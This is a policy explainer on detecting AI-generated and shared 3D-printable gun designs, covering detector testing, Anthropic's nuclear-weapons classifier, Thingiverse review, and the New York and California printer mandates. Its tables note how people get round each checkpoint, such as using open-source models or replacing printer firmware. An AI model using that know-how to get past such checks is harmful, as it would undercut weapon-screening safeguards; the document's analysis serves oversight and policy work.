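An evaluation of a layered system should first test each layer on its own, using the same collection of designs, and then test each later layer on the designs that earlier layers missed. For example, testers could send 1,000 dangerous designs, with photographs, to a service that has a picture filter and a shape filter. They would count how many designs each filter catches on its own, and then how many of the designs missed by the first filter are caught by the second.

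| What the testers measure | Dangerous designs tested | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture filter alone | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Shape filter alone | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Shape filter, only on designs the picture filter missed | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| Whole system | 1,000 | 90 | 9% |

In this invented example, 9% of dangerous designs get past both filters. Each filter misses 20% of them, so only 4% would get through if the misses were independent, but the shape filter misses 45% of the designs that the picture filter has missed. Improving the shape filter would reduce the 9% only if it caught more of those designs, since the picture filter already catches the rest.

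The evaluation should include a simple method for comparison, because a complicated detector that can't beat it isn't worth the extra cost. Arp and colleagues found that a basic linear classifier outperformed a neural network at finding software vulnerabilities on the same collection of code. Older, simpler methods also did well in both studies of 3D designs.

Testers should choose every threshold before they see the test results. Otherwise they can pick thresholds that suit the designs tested, and the detector will probably do worse on new ones. They should report the numbers of errors and designs along with the percentages, so that readers can calculate how high the true error rates might be. They should also report results separately for disguised copies, variants and wholly new designs, so that success on the easy cases doesn't hide failure on the hard ones.

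False alarms need the same breakdown, because a low average rate can hide a high rate for a few users. Suppose 1% of harmless requests are for look-alikes, and a service wrongly blocks 29% of those but only 0.01% of everything else. Its overall false-alarm rate is 0.3%, and someone who prints shelf brackets will almost never be blocked, but someone who makes costume props will have nearly a third of their requests refused. The evaluation should record who gets blocked, how long an appeal takes and how many people give up.

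Human reviewers who check flagged designs also make mistakes, so testers should measure how many dangerous designs they approve, how many harmless ones they reject and how long they take. The proportion of false alarms in the test should match real use, because a reviewer who knows that half the flagged designs are dangerous may examine each one carefully, but may pay much less attention after approving 30 harmless designs in a row.

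## Who should run the checks, and what the law now requires

The main candidates for running a detector are the AI service that generates a design, the website that hosts it, the slicing software that prepares it for printing and the printer that makes the object. New York and California have both chosen the printer, although an AI service usually has more information about what its customer wants.

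### Four places for a check

| Place | What the operator can examine | Whom the check reaches | How people can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI service | The request or photograph, the finished mesh and the customer's earlier requests | Customers of that service | Use an open-source model instead |
| File-sharing site | The mesh, its title, its description and its pictures | Everyone who downloads from that site | Share the file somewhere else |
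| Slicer | The whole mesh at its final size | Everyone who uses that program, wherever the file came from | Switch to another slicer |
| Printer | Often only the G-code | Everyone who uses that machine, wherever the file came from | Replace the printer's built-in software |

The company running an AI service is in the best position to screen designs. If a customer asks for a weapon by name, the company can tell what the shape is for before generating it. Customers also can't remove the company's checks. But those checks don't cover the gun files that people already share, or the designs that people make at home with open-source models.

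A file-sharing site covers almost the opposite cases. It can stop all later downloads of a known gun file from that site by removing the file once. But someone who gets a mesh from an AI service can print it without uploading it anywhere.

Slicers and printers handle files from every source, so they are the only places that could catch a design from an open-source model. Their weakness is that the owner controls them. A check that comes with new printers also spreads slowly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *In California and New York, a push to take aim at guns* (2026), the head of an industry association estimates that there are already more than 3 million 3D printers in the world. Suppose owners replace 15% of their printers each year, always with new ones. Three years after a mandate begins, the share of printers with the check would be

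1 − 0.85³ = 0.39, or 39%

An AI service can apply a new check to all its customers at once.

Checks can run in more than one place. Everytown Research calls on printer makers and software companies to block gun designs, on schools and libraries to restrict their own machines, and on online platforms to moderate gun files better. For AI-made designs, the service that generates them is the natural place to check first, with the slicer or printer as a backup for people who avoid that service.

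### What an AI service can do

A company can forbid weapon designs in its terms of use, but the rule does little without enforcement. Commercial image-to-3D services flagged almost none of the dangerous pictures that Liu and colleagues sent them. Anthropic has shown what a more serious effort might involve, although its check covers conversations about nuclear weapons rather than printable shapes.

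Anthropic built the check with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic, NNSA staff first spent a year testing the company's Claude models in a secure environment for dangerous answers. They then gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, signs that a conversation concerns weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the contents. The company turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations harmful or harmless as they happen.

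The NNSA had secrets to keep and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial examples. Anthropic took sample prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds more, some worrying and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent the scores to the agency, which checked whether they matched the correct labels. Anthropic then revised the classifier and repeated the process.

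The classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures also reveal the mix of prompts. All the errors were misses, so if *h* is the share of prompts that were harmful,

(1 − 0.948) × h = 1 − 0.962

which gives *h* = 0.73. Only about a quarter of the prompts were harmless. If there were 400 prompts in total, about 108 were harmless, and by the rule of three a clean result on 108 prompts is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 3%. That would be far too high for a service whose users almost never ask about nuclear weapons.

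Anthropic has since run the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experiment. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own staff, who didn't know it was running. The company says the classifier performed well in real use, but its account gives no error rates for that period.

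A design service could copy much of this. Public agencies hold seized weapons and know which features matter, so they could give a company a list of warning signs without sharing the underlying files. Artificial examples could also let outsiders test a detector whose catalogue has to stay secret. The comparison has limits, because the nuclear classifier reads words and a customer may upload only a photograph. Many people also ask for toy guns and costume props, while few have an innocent reason to ask how to build a nuclear weapon.

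### Human review on Thingiverse

Thingiverse, a large file-sharing site, uses an AI tool to scan uploads and flag suspicious files, according to Tom's Hardware's *We spoke with Thingiverse about its new AI-driven ghost gun detection*. A person then decides whether each flagged file is a weapon or a permitted object such as a prop or toy gun.

This division of labour suits a site where look-alikes are common. A reviewer can read the title and description and look at the uploader's pictures, which often show whether an object is a prop. The software can therefore use a lower threshold and catch more weapons, since a false alarm takes up a few minutes of the reviewer's time without causing the uploader to lose the file. Reviewers can't catch weapons the software misses, though, because they see only what it flags. Thingiverse has not given miss or false-alarm rates for either the software or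 the reviewers.

The arrangement would be hard to use for checks that run on the printer itself. Someone printing a bracket at midnight won't want to wait for a reviewer, and the printer would have to send the design to the company for the reviewer to judge it.

### New York's mandate

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on May 27, 2026, as part of the state budget. It prohibits anyone from selling or delivering a 3D printer in the state unless the printer has "blocking technology", but the prohibition doesn't apply yet. The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) contains the steps that have to come first:

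1. Within 90 days of the section taking effect, two state agencies and the State University of New York must convene a working group with experts in 3D printing, AI, digital security, firearms regulation and consumer safety.
2. Within a year of convening, the group must recommend minimum standards, including standards for the detection algorithm and safeguards against circumvention.
3. Within nine months of receiving the recommendations, the state must issue rules.
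4. One year after the rules, the ban on selling printers without the technology begins.

If the first period started on the day of signing, the recommendations would be due in August 2027, the rules in May 2028 and the ban in May 2029. The group can also stop the process by deciding that blocking technology isn't technologically feasible. The state then doesn't have to issue rules until the group changes its mind.

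The law's definition of a 3D printer also covers computer-controlled milling machines. The designs that printers must block include complete firearms, unfinished frames and receivers, conversion parts and any "major component of a firearm".

The state may also build a library of gun files, including scans of seized weapons. If it does, it must make the library available to printer makers, software vendors and other experts who work on detection. Users may not publish its contents. The library could give researchers the shared, controlled collection that Columbia University says they lack, and let independent groups test competing products on the same designs.

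Under the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), the attorney general can ask a court to stop unlawful sales, and anyone harmed by a violation can sue. A "gun industry member" also faces a civil penalty of $5,000 for each product, but state law defines that term elsewhere, and an ordinary printer company may not meet the definition. The only exception is for gunsmiths who hold state and federal licences and get written permission from the attorney general.

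### California's mandate

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2047 on September 26, 2026. CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), which collects the official summaries of each version, shows that legislators removed so much from the June bill that the final version is much weaker. The June bill would have set firm dates, required manufacturers to attest that each model complied, and required a published list of approved printers. Manufacturers who broke the rules would have faced civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and owners who disabled the check to make guns would have committed a crime.

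The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), drops all of that and makes the mandate depend on ASTM International, a private organisation that publishes technical standards. From July 1, 2027 at the latest, the California Department of Justice must check every three months whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology in 3D printers. If it has, the department must decide whether the standard demonstrates that the technology is feasible. The department has to issue its own requirements only if it finds that the standard does, and it then has 24 months to issue them. The sales ban begins one year after that.

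| When ASTM publishes a suitable standard | Latest date for California's requirements | Latest date for the sales ban |
|---|---|---|
| By July 1, 2027 | July 2029 | July 2030 |
| Just before July 1, 2029 | July 2031 | July 2032 |
| Not by July 1, 2029 | None | None |

The table assumes that the department finds the technology feasible as soon as the standard appears. If there is no standard by July 2029, the department can stop checking and the mandate may never take effect. TechRadar's *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing* reported after the signing that the standard was still unwritten. ASTM has no legal duty to write one. California may borrow from another state's standards when it drafts its requirements, but New York's rules can't replace the ASTM standard as the trigger for the mandate.

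The signed law also omits some guidance that regulators would have found useful. The June bill required them to set acceptable miss and false-alarm rates, barred them from demanding a miss rate of zero, and set a minimum standard for detecting commonly shared gun files. The signed law leaves all these choices to the department. Neither state defines "feasible", so whether screening counts as feasible may depend on the task that officials have in mind. Columbia University's results are good evidence that software can recognise known conversion devices, but no published test comes close to showing that it can recognise every design that would produce a gun.

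| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 3D printers and computer-controlled milling machines | Machines that build objects in layers |
| Designs to block | Firearms, unfinished frames and receivers, major components, conversion parts | Firearms and conversion devices |
| Exceptions | Licensed gunsmiths with written permission | Printers used only for entertainment props, and any others the department adds |
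| Penalties in the new law | $5,000 per product for gun industry members; lawsuits by the state and by people harmed | None |

Neither mandate requires people to change printers they already own, but owners may have trouble selling them. California's ban applies to any sale or paid transfer in the state, and the final text drops the June bill's exception for private resale of older printers. EFF (2026) said the New York bill would similarly expose people in the second-hand market to liability. California's department can create an exception for private sellers, and it would have good reason to, because a family selling a five-year-old printer can't add a detector to it.

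Other states may follow. TechRadar describes comparable measures in Colorado and Washington that had not become law.

### AI services are outside both mandates

Both laws regulate the sale of machines. Neither requires an AI service to check the designs it generates, or a file-sharing site to check the designs it hosts. A printing company that runs its own machines doesn't have to check customers' orders either, unless its printers came with the technology.

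Both laws would cover an AI-made gun design once it reached a covered printer, because they apply based on what a file would produce, regardless of its origin. The legal definitions cover more designs than the technology expected to meet them can reliably detect. New York's algorithm must determine whether a file can be used to make a firearm, even if nobody has seen the design before. The Los Angeles Times describes the planned technology as comparing each print job with a digital library of parts. This should catch an AI-made copy that closely resembles a known part, but it will usually miss a new mechanism.

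Other laws might affect AI companies indirectly. New York's budget also made it a crime to unlawfully possess, sell or distribute gun blueprints, according to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York’s Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*. A user who obtains an illegal design from an AI service could therefore face charges for possessing it. California already allows lawsuits against anyone who knowingly distributes gun-making code to unlicensed people in the state. It is unclear whether a company "knowingly" distributes a design that its software generated and no employee has seen. If courts decide that it doesn't, a company that never checks its outputs could be safer from lawsuits than one that checks and makes mistakes.

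AB 2047 exempts people from civil liability for sharing gun code if they do so solely to develop or test blocking technology, or to maintain a library for that purpose. An AI company could probably use the exemption if it built a detector for printers, but the text doesn't clearly cover a detector that runs only on the company's own website.

Both mandates also apply only to guns and gun parts, not to knuckle dusters, restricted keys or covers for card skimmers, all of which Liu and colleagues produced with image-to-3D models. An AI service that blocked these would be doing so voluntarily.

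### Prevention and enforcement

The main argument for the mandates is that existing laws punish people after they make a gun, whereas a block in the printer could stop them beforehand. Manhattan District Attorney Alvin Bragg told ABC7 New York that such technology "could be a complete game changer" (*New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns*, 2026). Supporters point to the growth of untraceable guns. The Los Angeles Times cites a federal report on privately made guns that police recovered in crimes, of which federal authorities received about 1,600 in 2017 and almost 27,500 in 2023. The report doesn't specify how many came from 3D printers, so the figures show a serious problem but not how much of it a printer check could prevent.

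David Tobin, who runs a community manufacturing group, replies that the conduct is already illegal and that the state should enforce existing laws. That would avoid burdening people who print harmless parts such as brackets. But police usually can't know that someone is printing a gun at home until the gun turns up, which is too late to prevent its manufacture.

A state mandate also applies only within that state, so the California Rifle & Pistol Association expects criminals to buy printers elsewhere. Bragg shares the concern about borders, but he wants manufacturers to act without waiting for a law. Prosecutors Against Gun Violence's *20 Prosecutors from Across the U.S. Pen Letter to Major Companies* (2026) describes a June letter in which he and other members of a national group asked three large manufacturers, Bambu Lab, Creality and Flashforge, to install blocking technology. The Syracuse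 Law Review's *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* predicts that New York and California together are big enough to make manufacturers include the technology in every market. That is plausible if one version is cheaper to produce than two, but less likely if the check is only software, which a manufacturer could easily leave out of printers for other states.

### Privacy

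A printer that screens for guns has to examine every job. Nearly all are harmless, and some are private, such as an inventor's prototype or a medical device for one patient. The privacy risk depends on what happens to the file. Tom's Hardware calls the commercial product 3D GUN'T "highly invasive" because it can use the printer's camera and pass personal data to the authorities.

Supporters can reply that neither law requires any of this. Both require only that an algorithm evaluate the file before printing starts. The algorithm could run on the user's own computer, since Columbia University's detectors needed only a laptop, and the printer then wouldn't need to send anyone the design or keep a record of it.

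The laws don't guarantee that outcome, however, because neither prohibits manufacturers from uploading jobs to a remote server or keeping copies. New York's working group must consider performance, circumvention and consistency with other laws, but it isn't required to consider privacy. Its members could still recommend that checks run locally and report nothing. That would answer most of the objection, but unlike with an online service, nobody would notice a user who submitted 20 variants of the same weapon, and no human could review a doubtful case.

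### Speech

American courts have disagreed for decades about when computer code counts as speech under the First Amendment. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047* (2026) reviews the cases and considers whether a mandate would force manufacturers to "speak" by installing particular software. It analyzes the June version of the bill, but the signed law defines blocking technology in nearly the same way.

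Some earlier decisions favour the objectors. In 2000, for example, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, the form of a program that people write and read. But in 2026 another appeals court considered New Jersey's ban on distributing printable gun files and decided that code can be speech but is also functional, so anyone who claims protection has to show that the code expresses something. A federal court in Florida then applied this reasoning to a challenge against California's restrictions and found too little evidence that the gun code was expressive.

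These rulings help the mandates, because a blocking algorithm and the instructions in a print job mostly tell a machine what to do, but they don't settle the matter. The committee called putting a limiting device on machines that can make far more than guns "a new step." A sculptor whose harmless artwork resembles a pistol would have a better First Amendment argument than someone with a working gun file, since the printer would be blocking an expressive object that is legal to make. So a low false-alarm rate would reduce legal risk as well as inconvenience.

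### Open-source printers

Many owners replace the software in their printers to improve print quality or add features. The June version of AB 2047 alarmed them because it could have made disabling the check a crime. Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill* reports EFF's argument that an earlier version would effectively have criminalised third-party open-source software. By June the crime applied only to people who intended to make guns or help others make them, and legislators later removed it.

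That answers the objection about prosecution but leaves a technical difficulty. Both laws define blocking technology as something "capable of ensuring" that a printer won't start a job until the algorithm has approved the file. A printer that accepts any replacement software can't ensure this. If regulators read the phrase strictly, manufacturers may have to lock their machines against replacement software, and printers with open designs could disappear from shops in both states. If they read it loosely, a buyer could take home a compliant printer and remove the check the same day by replacing its software.

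California's June bill tried to avoid this choice by telling regulators to consider designs compatible with open-source printers, provided they were as hard to defeat. The final law permits such designs but doesn't mention them. New York asks its working group for safeguards that "reduce the risk" of circumvention, which suggests the check doesn't have to be impossible to remove. This looser reading seems more sensible, because an unremovable check would burden every hobbyist who modifies a printer. EFF also points out that a determined gun maker can build a printer from widely available equipment.

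### Gun rights and the guns themselves

The California Rifle & Pistol Association also argues that the mandate raises serious Second Amendment concerns. Since 2022, the Supreme Court has required gun regulations to fit the country's historical tradition if they restrict conduct that the amendment covers. The Senate committee's staff thought AB 2047 was fairly safe from a Second Amendment challenge because it sets conditions on the commercial sale of machines and doesn't regulate guns directly.

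New York's new gun legislation also bans the sale of semi-automatic pistols that people can easily convert into machine guns. WXXI News' *Gun groups sue over NY law* (2026) reports that the National Rifle Association and other groups challenged the ban in federal court in Buffalo. The suit doesn't concern printers, but its outcome matters for screening. Sam Levy of Everytown says the ban aims to make conversion devices obsolete, because they fit only one vulnerable type of pistol. If shops sold only pistols that the devices didn't fit, detecting printed copies would matter less. However, the ban lets current owners keep their pistols, so the devices would still fit many guns for many years.
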